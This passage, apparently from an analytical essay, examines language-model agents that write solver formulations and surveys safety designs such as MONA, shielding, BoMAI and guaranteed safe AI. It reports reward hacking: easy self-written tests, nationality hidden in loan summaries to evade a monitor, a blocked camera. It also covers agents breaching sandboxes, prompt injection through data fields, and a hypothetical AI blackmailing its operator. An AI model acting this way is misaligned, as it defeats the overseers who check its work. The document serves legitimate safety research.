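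OptiMUS, which Stanford researchers developed at about the same time, writes the whole formulation from a description. *From Soliloquy to Agora* (Lin, Ling and colleagues, 2026) lists its four roles as manager, formulator, programmer and evaluator.

Language models write problems for classical planners too. In LLM+P, also from 2023, a language model translates a request into a list of starting facts and a goal. A classical planner finds a sequence of actions, which the language model then describes in ordinary words. Because people still supply the file that defines the actions, the language model cannot add an action, though it can get the goal wrong. Other researchers have since let language models write the action definitions as well.

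Current systems mostly follow OptiMUS. On IndustryOR, a benchmark of industrial problems, Xie reports 46% accuracy for ORPilot with GPT-4o, compared with 37% for the latest OptiMUS. With the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, ORPilot reached 75%. Microsoft's OptiMind uses hints from experts during both training and use (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Right Answers, Costly Models*).

Another approach replaces the team of agents with a single language model in a good harness, the software that runs the model's code and controls its input. In *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) let one model write code, run it, check the result and revise, in a Python session that stays open. On nine benchmarks (2,634 problems), this raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, from 46% to 65%. OptiMUS with the same model scored 61%. A second version, which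 also keeps the formulation in a separate file, reached 68%. The file is useful to human readers, but the model can edit it at any time.

### Two tests on realistic work

Many benchmarks give the model a tidy textbook problem. *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) instead gave agents 107 tasks, each with a written brief and several data files. Each agent had 45 minutes without internet access, and its program then had five minutes to find a plan. A hidden checker tested whether the plan obeyed every hard rule and scored its quality.

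The best of fourteen combinations of model and harness, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex, passed 35.5% of all tasks and 20.6% of the hard ones. It produced a feasible plan for about 57% of tasks, and part of the gap between feasible and passing plans comes from a strict standard. Where the checker has a proven bound on the best possible result, a plan fails if it is worse than the reference plan by a fifth or more of the distance between the reference and the bound. For example, if the reference plan cost $1,000,000 and the bound were $999,500, a plan costing $1,000,100 would fail, though few businesses would mind the extra $100.

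The failures before that point matter more for safety. In 54.8% of the runs that did not pass, the first error was in the modeling, where the agent missed an operational rule or encoded it incorrectly.

OR-License, from October 2026, uses 31 tasks from paid consulting projects worth $3.68 million in total. Agents receive the client's original material, with identifying details removed, and can question a simulated client, who gives business facts but no technical advice. Hidden programs check each plan and compare it with the solution that the real client accepted. The main score is

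> score = share of runs with a feasible plan × average quality of the feasible plans

where a quality of 100% matches the expert. Among eleven models in the main test, Grok 4.6 did best, with 88.4% × 97.9% = 86.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.0% in the same harness, Claude Code, and 93.6% in Codex. Newer models have come out since both tests, so the scores probably understate what agents can do now.

When agents obeyed the rules, their plans were about as good as the experts', with average quality between 97% and 101% for every model. Most of the shortfall came from plans that broke a rule.

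The timing of questions may be one reason. The agents asked between 87% and 98% of their questions before writing any solver code. But a conflict like the depot's appears only when the solver runs, and an agent that has stopped asking questions will resolve it on its own. Later questions were sometimes more productive. For one model, 71% of the questions it asked while checking a complete plan led to a confirmed fix, whereas no model exceeded 37% for its opening questions.

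Agents also called a general-purpose solver less often than the experts did, in 78.0% of tasks on average against 93.5%. They more often used simple rules for building a plan (29.6% against 19.4%) and listed candidates one by one (12.3% against 3.2%). These methods can work well, and some solutions combined them with a solver. But a plan made without a solver usually comes without proof that it is the best.

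### Correct but slow

A correct formulation can still be slow to solve. Li, Huang and colleagues built 561 tasks, each with an expert formulation for comparison, and tested eleven language models. For every model, most of the programs that reached the right answer took longer to solve than the expert's.

In one task, a company divides a pool of labor among many production blocks, each of which can run in ten ways. GPT-5.5 created a variable for every way of running every block. The expert formulated the dual problem, with one variable for the price of labor and one for each block. Both versions reached the same optimal value, but GPT-5.5's took 236 times as long to solve. In another task, the ratio was 178. Even among correct programs with fewer variables and constraints than the expert's, 57% took longer to solve.

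A slow formulation can weaken the solver's guarantee. If an expert's formulation takes 5 seconds to solve, one that takes 236 times as long needs about 20 minutes. Under a five-minute limit like ORAgentBench's, the solver would stop early and return a plan with an optimality gap, or no plan at all. An agent might then switch to a quick rule of thumb, which has no certificate.

### An optimal plan for the wrong problem

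Certificates of optimality have never shown that the formulation is correct, even when people wrote it, but now a language model may write it instead. A human modeler who leaves out a rule often knows the depot and may notice that the result is odd. A language model can write a new formulation for every request, in minutes, for someone who could not have written one.

Leaving out a rule is also the more common kind of mistake. *ASTOR* (2026) compares wrong answers from several methods with the known optimum. A result better than the optimum suggests a missing rule, and a worse one suggests an extra or overly strict rule. Five solver-based methods together produced 242 results that were better than the optimum and 108 that were worse. Missing rules therefore seem to account for about 70% of these errors, although *ASTOR* concludes that they are almost always the cause.

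The comparison also misses some omissions, because a missing rule does not always change the answer. *ORGEval* (2025) gives examples of wrong formulations that return the right value for particular data. The same can happen at the depot if the agent omits the leased van's limit of 40 parcels. In an ordinary week without a gas leak, that van carries 20 parcels a day, so the solver still returns the correct plan at the correct cost of $200. In a week with 150 parcels a day, the correct plan fills the leased van and sends 30 parcels a day by courier, for $200 + 5 × 30 × $3 = $650. With the faulty formulation, the solver still returns $200, because it puts 70 parcels a day in the leased van.

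Reading the formulation would not always reveal the error, because the code can omit a rule that the formulation includes. *OptArgus* (2026) describes such cases. In its example, the missing rule sets today's stock equal to yesterday's stock plus deliveries minus sales. Without it, a plan can include stock that came from nowhere, and the solver chooses such a plan because free stock lowers the cost. The solver is then solving a problem that isn't in any document the user has seen.

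Comparing several formulations can help or hurt, depending on how the system chooses between them. Suppose an agent writes ten formulations and each has a 20% chance of missing a rule that matters. The chance that at least one does is

> 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

if the errors are independent. Picking the cheapest plan would therefore usually pick a faulty formulation, much as a solver comparing noisy estimates picks the most flattering one. Lin and colleagues use agreement instead. Several teams of agents, some of them with different language models, work separately, then debate until their solved results match or they run out of rounds. Agreement catches independent slips. It is less help when every team misreads an ambiguous request in the same way.

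### Repairs that relax the rules

The depot's third repair drops the halt, and dropping constraints is an ordinary option in repair systems. In *OptiRepair*, Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2026) gave agents supply-chain formulations that no plan could satisfy. The agents could use the solver to identify conflicting rules, change numbers, and relax or drop a constraint. The first phase counted as a success when the solver found an optimal plan.

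Twenty-two commercial models restored a solvable formulation in 27.6% of cases on average, compared with 97.2% for small models that Ao and colleagues trained for the task. But roughly one in four feasible repairs broke basic supply-chain management principles. For instance, relaxing a capacity limit might let one stage of the chain order ten times what it could physically handle. Ao and colleagues therefore added a second phase, with five fixed checks of whether the plan makes operational sense. With both phases, their trained models succeeded on 81.7% of problems and the best commercial models on 42.2%.

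Many of the bad repairs may be misdiagnoses, so these figures do not show that agents relax constraints to get out of a difficult task. However, a loop that treats "the solver found a plan" as success gives an agent no reason to prefer a faithful repair to an easy one. A prompt in *Canonical Intermediate Representation for LLM-based optimization problem formulation and code generation* (2026) even tells one agent to focus on whether the formulation runs and can be solved, "not answer correctness", though other agents in such a system may check correctness.

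*Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (2026) uses ordinary software to reject any repair that changes a part of the formulation not listed as editable. The definitions of the user's requirements cannot be changed. The system can also return "no plan exists" as a valid answer. At the depot, it could leave the two Wednesday rules in place and report the conflict, which the manager needs to know about.

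Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs with Direction-Scope Control for Combinatorial Solver Refinement*, address a related problem in programs that language models write to solve routing and packing problems directly. Repairs often broke things that had worked. In one run, a single large revision took a program from solving all five test cases to solving none. They therefore tell the model to make smaller changes as more cases succeed. This is an instructed limit, unlike the frozen requirements, which are enforced. The instruction made revisions smaller on average, but the model could still have rewritten everything.

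### Rewards that depend on the answer

Training could make careless repairs into a habit. Several groups train language models by rewarding formulations whose solved value matches a known answer. *PEARL* (2026) uses

> reward = reward for correct format + reward for a matching objective value

and its scorer does not separately require the solver to have finished with a proven optimum. *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* (2026) relies on similar evidence, while noting that code can omit a constraint even when the formulation behind it is correct. The depot's program with no limit on the leased van would earn full marks in an ordinary week.

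Developers can close some of these gaps. The reward in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) includes checks that the objective and constraints are complete and that the objective depends on the decisions. The last check should catch a program that hard-codes the expected answer.

A gap in a reward matters for any safeguard that exists only as a constraint. If deleting constraints increases the reward during training, a model may learn to delete them, including the ones that protect people. The gap alone is not evidence that a model has learned to do this.

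### Instructions hidden in the data

A conventional planner reads a delivery table as numbers and labels. If a customer types "this parcel has no size limit" into the address field, the planner treats it as part of the address, but a language model might treat it as an instruction. This is called prompt injection, and *SecPO* (2026) cites a ranking that puts it first among threats to AI agents.

Defenses are improving but remain incomplete. *SecPO* reports that the strongest of three adaptive attacks succeeded 94.0% of the time against the best previously defended model and 13.3% of the time against the paper's own model. The tests used general agents, not agents that write formulations for solvers.

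Researchers who build language-model agents that write problems for solvers have mostly assumed that the input data is trustworthy. *Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) used trusted inputs in its experiments and lists prompt injection, poisoned memory and unsafe code as untested threats. ORPilot may reduce the risk from untrusted data by keeping data in separate files that agents read through code, but one of its agents still inspects the raw tables.

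An attack of this kind would only need a competitor's note that caused the language model to drop one rule. The solver would still work correctly, but it would find the best plan for a problem without that rule.

### Which safeguards survive?

The planners described earlier combined up to five safeguards. A language model in the modeler's place affects them differently.

| Safeguard | Does it survive? | What it depends on |
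|---|---|---|
| Fixed action menu | Disappears for an agent that can run any code | Whether the agent gets a programming language or a few fixed tools |
| Bounded objective | Weakens | Whether anyone checks the limits that the agent wrote |
| No memory between runs | Holds for the solver, weakens for some agents | Whether the agent keeps notes from earlier tasks |
| Human review of plans | Weakens | Whether people see the formulation and the plan, or only an explanation |
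| Separate protective system | Holds | Whether the agent can change it |

The action menu is the biggest safeguard lost. The solver still cannot choose an action that has no variable in the final formulation, but the agent can add variables before then. Because the agent works by writing and running programs, only the sandbox limits what else it can do. ORAgentBench's sandbox had no internet connection, but the incident at OpenAI in July 2026 showed that agents can find gaps in sandboxes that people believe to be closed.

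Changes to the objective are subtler. The manager asked about one week, but to be helpful, an agent might add a credit for having extra vans on Friday. In the earlier example, such a credit made the solver lease ten vans when only one was needed. The agents in OR-License made mistakes of this general kind. Errors in the objective or in the treatment of uncertainty made up 69% of Grok 4.6's recorded errors. Human experts replaced the client's stated goal with a working substitute more often than the agents did, in 38.7% of tasks compared with 26.4%, but clients had reviewed and accepted the experts' results.

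Lin and colleagues' system keeps a memory of earlier formulations, fixes and debates, and uses it in later tasks. This improves accuracy without retraining, but it also lets one run influence the next, which doesn't happen in ordinary solvers. The stored examples have passed a solver's checks but not necessarily a person's, so a faulty formulation that happened to give the right value could become a template.

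Human review remains possible, and the formulation is a good thing to review because it is far easier to read than a neural network, even when the problem is huge. One OR-License task has roughly 10 million variables and 5 million constraints, but a single line of code in a loop can create thousands of constraints. The reviewer has to read the code itself, because the plain-English explanation also comes from a language model and may describe what the code was meant to do rather than what it does.

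An earlier comparison suggested that solvers have another safeguard because they score plans within a formulation rather than by trying them in the world. This is still true of the solver, but the agent learns from what happens when its code runs, so it can discover things about the computer that nobody described to it.

### Keeping the checks outside the language model

Some designs restore many of the safeguards that others lose. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, studied the choice of start times for ten schools in San Francisco. Each school can start at one of three times, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible timetables. They compared agents that wrote their own code with one that had only four tools. The tools fix or forbid a school's start time, change the balance between two goals, cap one goal, and undo an earlier change.

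The agent with four tools can misunderstand a parent, but every formulation it can produce describes a valid timetable, in which each school has exactly one start time. The tools restrict which problems the agent can write, just as the solver's action menu restricts which solutions it can choose.

Restricting the agent to tools did not make it less useful. Drossman and colleagues had language models play 436 principals, parents and officials, each with private preferences, and counted how often the conversation ended with the best possible timetable for that person. The agent with tools succeeded 65.1% of the time, against 31.4% for a general chatbot that wrote its own code. Most of that gap came from background information about the schools, which raised the success rate to 50.2%, and a more readable display of the results, which raised it to 54.8%. Switching from code to tools added the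 remaining ten points.

Conversation mattered even more, since the same agent with tools succeeded only 16.7% of the time when it had to answer after one message. People often discovered what they wanted by seeing a timetable they disliked, so human review here improved the formulation as well as catching errors. The study's use of simulated people is a weakness, and the more structured designs helped less with newer models. Neither point affects the validity of the timetables, which comes from the tools.

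Google uses a language model to write part of a planner, but the planner runs without the model. AlphaEvolve, a system Google DeepMind announced in 2025, has language models propose programs and an automatic evaluator score them. One result is a short scoring rule for Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centers. Google reports that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Google preferred the rule to a neural network partly because engineers could read it, debug it and predict what it would do.

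The finished rule only takes in facts about a job and a machine and returns a number, whatever the language models knew about Google. It cannot send an email or revise itself. The extra capacity is not power-seeking, because Google asked for it and decides how to use it. This arrangement relies on the rule being short enough to understand, which a 50,000-line program would not be in practice. Similarly, ORPilot can save a whole formulation as a structured file and later rebuild the solver code from it without calling a language model, so a company could approve the file once and reuse it.

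NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used both a simulator and human review to check a language model's plans before sending them to a rover. In December 2025, it had Claude plan two drives for the Perseverance rover on Mars, of about 210 and 246 meters. Claude chose the waypoints from orbital images and wrote the commands. Engineers then ran the commands through a simulated copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables. They also adjusted part of a route because ground-level images, which Claude had not seen, showed some sand ripples more clearly.

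The simulator resembles the monitor in a Simplex design, but a rover drives at most once a day, so NASA has time to check each drive thoroughly. Most depots lack that time, and a company that generates thousands of plans every morning would have to automate nearly all of the checking.

### Nobody has looked for power-seeking

None of these studies tested whether agents use formulations to gain resources or access for themselves. ORAgentBench scores only the final plan. It records everything the agents do but, by its own account, does not yet provide a complete audit of that behavior. Reviewers also removed shortcuts and opportunities to cheat before the test, which is sensible for measuring skill but leaves less misconduct to observe. Wang and colleagues did examine the agents' working records and sorted the errors into eight categories, such as data, constraints and objectives, but none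 covers an agent that takes something it was not supposed to have.

Searching the existing records for power-seeking would be worthwhile but largely inconclusive. OR-License's main test comprises 31 × 11 × 5 = 1,705 runs. If someone read them all and found none, the rule of three would put the rate below about 1 in 570. The incidents in Anthropic's scan of cybersecurity tests were much rarer than that, and a problem that rare would probably not appear in 1,705 runs.

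A purpose-built test could be more informative. Researchers could ask an agent to write a solver problem that divides a company's computers among several projects, including the agent's own operation. A second version would use the same numbers but label that project as something unrelated, such as payroll. Relabeling a variable does not change which plans are optimal, so if the agent's own project consistently received more computers than payroll did, the difference would have to come from the language model.

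## Can bounded objectives and fixed action menus be built into more capable systems?

Drossman and colleagues could restrict their timetable agent to four tools because choosing start times for ten schools is such a small task. A system for general work has no comparably short list of useful actions, so its designers have to limit it in some other way.

To work in a more capable system, a planner's limits would have to hold even if the system understood them, which no solver does. They would also have to cover the indirect effects of permitted actions, such as what people do after reading the system's advice. And they would have to leave the system useful enough that people didn't switch to something less restricted.

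Five proposals each copy part of a planner's design.

| Proposal | What it copies from planners | What replaces the hand-written formulation |
|---|---|---|
| Boxed myopic agent | An objective that ends with the run | A world model that the agent learns |
| MONA | A short horizon | Training rewards plus an overseer's judgment |
| Shielding | A menu without forbidden actions | A formal rule and a model of the surroundings |
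| Guaranteed safe AI | A certificate that a separate program can check | A large world model and a safety specification |
| Objective-driven AI | Search for the best plan under constraints | A neural network trained on sensor data, plus guardrails |

### A sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent that gains nothing from influence outside one room. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. The agent chooses its text only to maximize its total reward in the current episode. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn no reward.

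The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who cannot leave until the episode ends. By then, every reward the agent was trying to maximize is final. Power over the outside world therefore cannot increase its reward, even if it knows how to get that power. Similarly, spare vans had no value in the depot solver's objective until the modeler added a credit for having them on Friday evening.

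However, the agent has to learn its world model from experience, and it can't tell from ordinary experience whether its reward is the number the operator types or the number in the computer's memory, because the two are the same unless someone tampers with the memory. If its world model used the number in memory, the agent might gain by persuading the operator to start an outside process that would later change that number.

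Cohen and colleagues address this by making the agent favor world models that use little memory during an episode. Each candidate world model is a computer program, and its starting weight is proportional to

> β^ℓ

where ℓ is the number of memory cells available to the program during an episode and β is a number between 0 and 1. A program that tracks the outside world as well as the room should need more cells. Suppose it needs ten more, and the two programs would otherwise be equally likely. It then starts out 1,024 times less likely if β is 0.5, and 10 billion times less likely if β is 0.1. Ordinary episodes fit both programs equally well, so the gap remains.

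The main safety theorem concerns what happens as β approaches 0. The probability then approaches 1 that, from some episode onward, the agent always plans with a world model in which its rewards don't depend on the outside effects of its current actions. The argument needs four assumptions:

- The true world is among the programs that the agent considers.
- Any highly accurate program that does link rewards to those outside effects needs more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate program does.
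- Nobody has tampered with the computer.
- No information leaves the room while the door is closed.

The first assumption makes BoMAI impossible to run, because the agent would have to simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives. The second is the most doubtful. Cohen and colleagues found that among successful programs on a public leaderboard, memory use rose with the size of the environment, but this is only loosely related to what they assume. The true world model also needs some memory, so a harsher memory penalty lowers its starting weight. This loosens their bound on how often a human mentor has to take over while the agent learns.

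The theorem also doesn't establish when the safe period begins. A later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), argues only informally that the agent should learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knows enough about the outside world to make dangerous plans.

Even an agent with no interest in the outside world could harm it through bad advice, because the agent is rewarded for convincing the operator, whether or not it is right. Cohen and colleagues reply that people could use later episodes to ask for the best objections to an earlier proposal. They also consider blackmail, in which the agent threatens outside harm unless it gets a high reward, and point out that the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. These replies are reasonable for proposals that people can check at leisure, but weaker for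 advice whose faults appear only in use, such as a recommendation for a drug with a rare side effect.

Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI would eventually earn at least as much reward as its human mentor, and they expect it to do far better. But the sealed room limits BoMAI's uses. For example, it could help design a delivery network but not reroute vans during the day.

### One step at a time

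MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) applies a similar idea to systems that people can actually build. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed it at Google DeepMind to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They were most concerned about hacks that take several steps, because an early step can undermine the checks on a later one.

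Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose the action with the highest value of

> reward now + expected later rewards

whereas MONA replaces the second term:

> reward now + the overseer's approval of this step

The overseer's approval is an estimate of how useful the step will be later. The system can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer. The overseer does not approve a strange first step that helps later for reasons nobody understands, so training does not reinforce it.

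Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA against ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model checked whether the test cases were correct but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, which bad code could pass. It scored high in training but low on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it scored lower in training but wrote better code.

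In the second setting, the same model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time, and nationality predicted it every time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality.

The ordinarily trained model learned to signal an applicant's nationality through the tone of its summaries. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. Her summary described her finances as sound when the application listed her as Welsh, but included a warning that she had very little disposable income when the researchers changed only her nationality, to English. The monitor did not detect this, and penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. Swapping nationalities across the applications greatly reduced the ordinary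 model's score but did not affect the MONA model, which did about as well as possible without using nationality.

The third setting was a grid with two blocks, a hole and a camera. The program earned 1 point for pushing a block into the hole and lost 0.01 for each step. The game was supposed to end after one block, when the camera detected it falling in. But a program that first blocked the camera's view could push in both. If the intended solution took 8 steps and the one that blocked the camera took 20, for example, they would score 0.92 and 1.80. Programs that optimized over many steps learned to block the camera, and the one-step program did not.

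A fourth experiment was inconclusive, although it most resembled the case of the pricing programs that learned to keep prices high. Two language models bid against each other in a series of auctions. With ordinary training, they tried ways of coordinating, such as opening with a bid of 0.0001 to signal a high limit and 0.01 to signal a low one. But they never settled on one, so there was no collusion for MONA to prevent.

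Farquhar and colleagues also prove that, at each step, MONA gives a system no incentive to influence later states or rewards. This holds even if the system knows how to cheat undetectably, so MONA meets the first condition better than a ban on particular tricks would. But the proof covers only the incentives that this training creates, and a model could still pursue other aims it acquired earlier.

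MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming setting, the model could still write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. Designers therefore have to keep steps small enough for the overseer to judge. The system also has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

The approval must not depend on real outcomes either, which rules out an obvious way to make it more accurate. In a variation of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading the summary. The model being trained learned to influence the copy through the summary's tone, and nationality again affected the decisions.

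MONA loses performance because it relies on the overseer's foresight. AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA can still improve on an expert. If the approval correctly reflects how well the expert would do from each resulting position, the trained system does at least as well as the expert.

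MONA's developers did not recommend it for the systems of January 2025, because monitoring could still catch most reward hacking. Eighteen months later, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents spent days working on ways to trick a scoring program, which strengthens the case for using MONA.

### Shields

Shielding blocks actions that would break a formal rule, without changing the system's objective. The shield is a separate program with a description of how actions change the surroundings. It uses this description to identify situations from which the system can still obey the rule, and permits only actions that lead to those situations.

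Suppose an electric van must never run out of power away from its charger, and each street uses one unit of charge. The van has 5 units left and is 3 streets from the charger. Driving one more street outward would leave it with 4 units for the 4 streets back, so the shield allows it. A second street would leave 3 units for 5 streets, so the shield blocks it. A simpler check that blocked only moves that would empty the battery would let the van continue until it had 1 unit left and was 7 streets away.

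A shield can therefore prevent harmful sequences of permitted actions, as long as someone has described the harm. In effect, it gives the system an action menu that changes with the situation. Understanding the rule would not help a system break it if every action had to pass through the shield. The industrial protective layers described earlier work similarly, but usually hand control to a simpler controller instead of removing options.

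The shield is reliable only to the extent that its description of the surroundings is accurate. If snow doubles the charge needed to drive each street, the van in the example will be stranded even though the shield approved every move. Farquhar and colleagues consider action limits sensible in low-risk settings that people understand well, and cite the data-center version of this approach. They doubt that such limits suit general-purpose AI, because there are usually very many ways to do something in the real world, and blocking a few leaves the rest available.

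One response is to let the shield use a learned world model, so that nobody has to describe everything by hand. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) does this with a kind of neural network that predicts a compressed representation of what cameras will see. This representation doesn't directly give quantities such as distance, so other networks estimate them from it. The shield checks each planned movement against the physical limits, allowing for prediction error, before accepting it.

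Conformal prediction, the statistical technique behind such allowances, sets the margin from past errors. Suppose engineers compare predictions with reality on 99 test drives, and in 95 of them the network overestimated the closest distance to an obstacle by at most 30 centimeters. If the rule requires 1 meter, the shield should require a predicted distance of at least 1.3 meters. The margin will be too small no more than 5% of the time if new drives resemble the test drives.

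Stronger search could undermine that last condition through the optimizer's curse, since the planner would pick more movements that look safe only because of a prediction error. Engineers can reduce the problem by measuring errors on movements the planner itself chose, but they would have to repeat the measurements whenever they improved the planner.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes something like a solver's certificate for AI systems in general. The proposal has three parts:

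- **A world model** describes how the AI system and its surroundings behave.
- **A safety specification** states which outcomes are acceptable.
- **A verifier** produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in that world model, such as an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

The world model and specification together correspond to a planner's formulation. The guarantee corresponds to the certificate, except that it concerns safety instead of optimality.

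It also has a certificate's main weakness, because it applies only within the world model. Suppose a proof limits the chance of a serious accident to one in a million per year, but there is a 1% chance that the world model omits something important. The proof offers no protection in that case, so the best limit it can support is

> 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 1%

The real risk may be much lower, but the proof cannot show that. Making the proof a thousand times stricter would barely change the result.

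Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to overestimate danger where possible. It can omit everything else, and the guarantee can use several world models instead of one. This seems achievable for a cooling system. But for a system that advises governments, the relevant effects would include how millions of people respond, and listing them would be about as hard as writing a complete objective, which Russell thinks nobody can do.

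Finding a proof may also be difficult, but the AI can do that. For example, engineers might want to show that a neural network controlling a tank always returns it to a normal temperature. One kind of certificate is a formula that assigns each state of the tank a number, which must fall at each step until the temperature is normal. Finding such a formula may take a long search, but checking it is much easier. Ammann describes this division of labor in *Safeguarded AI*, where AI does the searching and a small trusted program does the checking.

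Proofs could also make it harder for AI to cheat during training. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple argues that a proof is harder to game than a set of tests because it has to cover every case. The easy tests in the first MONA experiment show why this matters. But a specification can also be too easy to meet. If it requires a sorting program's output to be in order but not to contain all the original items, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. Ammann accepts that, as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully.

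### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, has been developing this approach since mid-2024 with a budget of £59 million. ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its safety.

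One part of the programme was to train specialized AI for the purpose. Dalrymple, who then ran the programme, stopped this work in late 2025 because general AI models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million for this work went instead to building tools for writing and checking proofs.

ARIA also scaled back the applications. In April 2025, nine teams were working on quantitative guarantees for AI in safety-critical settings, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One current project, described on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, builds mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains, and its team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry. Existing projects will run to completion, but ARIA cancelled the planned second round for physical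 systems. It said AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can obtain such a system and run it without one.

Ammann, who now directs the programme, published a revised plan in May 2026. She thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before and puts cybersecurity first. ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. There is some precedent in an earlier American military programme, where formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

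The programme will end in 2027, probably without having shown that a highly capable AI can work behind a gatekeeper. In the incidents of 2026, several agents got through barriers that people believed to be closed. The programme's new focus could still help with this problem, since one aim of the cybersecurity projects is to contain AI agents. Ammann leaves open how much of the work people can safely delegate to AI, because that depends partly on how well aligned the AI is.

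### Objective-driven AI

The computer scientist Yann LeCun proposes a system that works much like a planner but learns its model of the world. In a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) presented the idea as a route to AI systems that can reason and plan "yet are steerable and safe". His company, AMI Labs, is now developing it and names industrial process control among its intended uses.

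In slides from April 2026, LeCun describes how the system chooses what to do. It first forms a representation of the current situation. It then searches through possible sequences of actions and uses its world model to predict where each would lead. It picks the sequence that best accomplishes the task, subject to safety guardrails:

> minimize task cost(predicted outcome), subject to guardrails(predicted states)

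A planner that uses a neural network to predict the results of its actions, and searches those predictions for the best action, is close to model predictive control. The case for its safety is that it can produce an action only through the search, so a guardrail is part of how it chooses. A language model, by contrast, can ignore an instruction in its prompt.

But the guardrail enforces limits only on predicted outcomes. If the world model wrongly predicts that a robot arm will miss a person, the guardrail will permit the movement. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, notes that planning can fail when predictions become inaccurate, especially in conditions unlike those in training. It proposes a world model that adapts while in use. This might correct some errors, but it would also make earlier safety tests less informative, because the world model would have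 changed since it was tested.

A guardrail also cannot protect something that the world model doesn't represent. AMI Labs says its world models ignore unpredictable details, which makes prediction easier. Some of those details, such as the movements of a child near a machine, might matter for safety. Researchers would have to check that the representation keeps the information the guardrails need, which is harder for ideas such as deception than for distances and temperatures.

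Published results are still modest. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which French Tech Journal's *V-JEPA 2.1* attributes to LeCun's research team, learns a world model directly from images and uses it to plan. The paper reports improvements in data efficiency, planning time and training stability, but presents no test of guardrails. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) builds on *LeWorldModel* and begins to add safety limits, aiming for control that is safe with a stated probability.

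In October, the newsletter French Tech Journal (2026) reported on a paper whose five authors all listed AMI Labs as their affiliation. Most earlier research by the company's members still had ties to previous employers, such as Meta. In September, Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»* reported that the company was still in the research and building stage and had disclosed no product plans or timetable. There is therefore no public record of a deployed system that could test the guardrails.

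*LeWorldModel* can plan only over short horizons, which limits how far ahead it could plan to benefit from an acquisition. The paper describes this as a shortcoming and suggests a hierarchy of world models as a remedy. The October paper introduces such a hierarchy, in which each level predicts further ahead than the one below. If the hierarchy works, the short horizon will disappear unless designers keep it for safety.

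## What does this mean for tool AI and comprehensive AI services?

Shields and guardrails restrain systems that carry out their own plans. Tool AI instead computes and displays information or plans, and people decide what to do next. Comprehensive AI services let some components act, but give each one a bounded task. Both proposals borrow from the way industrial planners work, and the debate about tool AI began with the example of a route planner.

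### Google Maps as a model for advanced AI

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of AI. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the part of his critique about tools. Karnofsky objected that the institute simply assumed advanced AI would be an agent with goals. He gave the example of Google Maps, which already planned routes far better than he could but only scored the possible routes and displayed the best one.

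As Karnofsky describes them, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximize some quantity, given a set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows it to the user, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. He thought programmers could separate the calculation from the action in practically all modern software, and that a tool should therefore be the default picture of advanced AI. If a tool needed more data to answer well, it could recommend collecting some.

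Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied that Google Maps was too simple to be a guide. He used Rubik's Cube as a comparison. Mathematicians needed decades of research and specially written programs to find a method that solves any position in at most 20 moves. To outdo them, an AI would have to do original research and write its own programs. One reader commented that such a system seemed much more effective, and potentially much riskier, than a chess program that searches a fixed, narrow representation.

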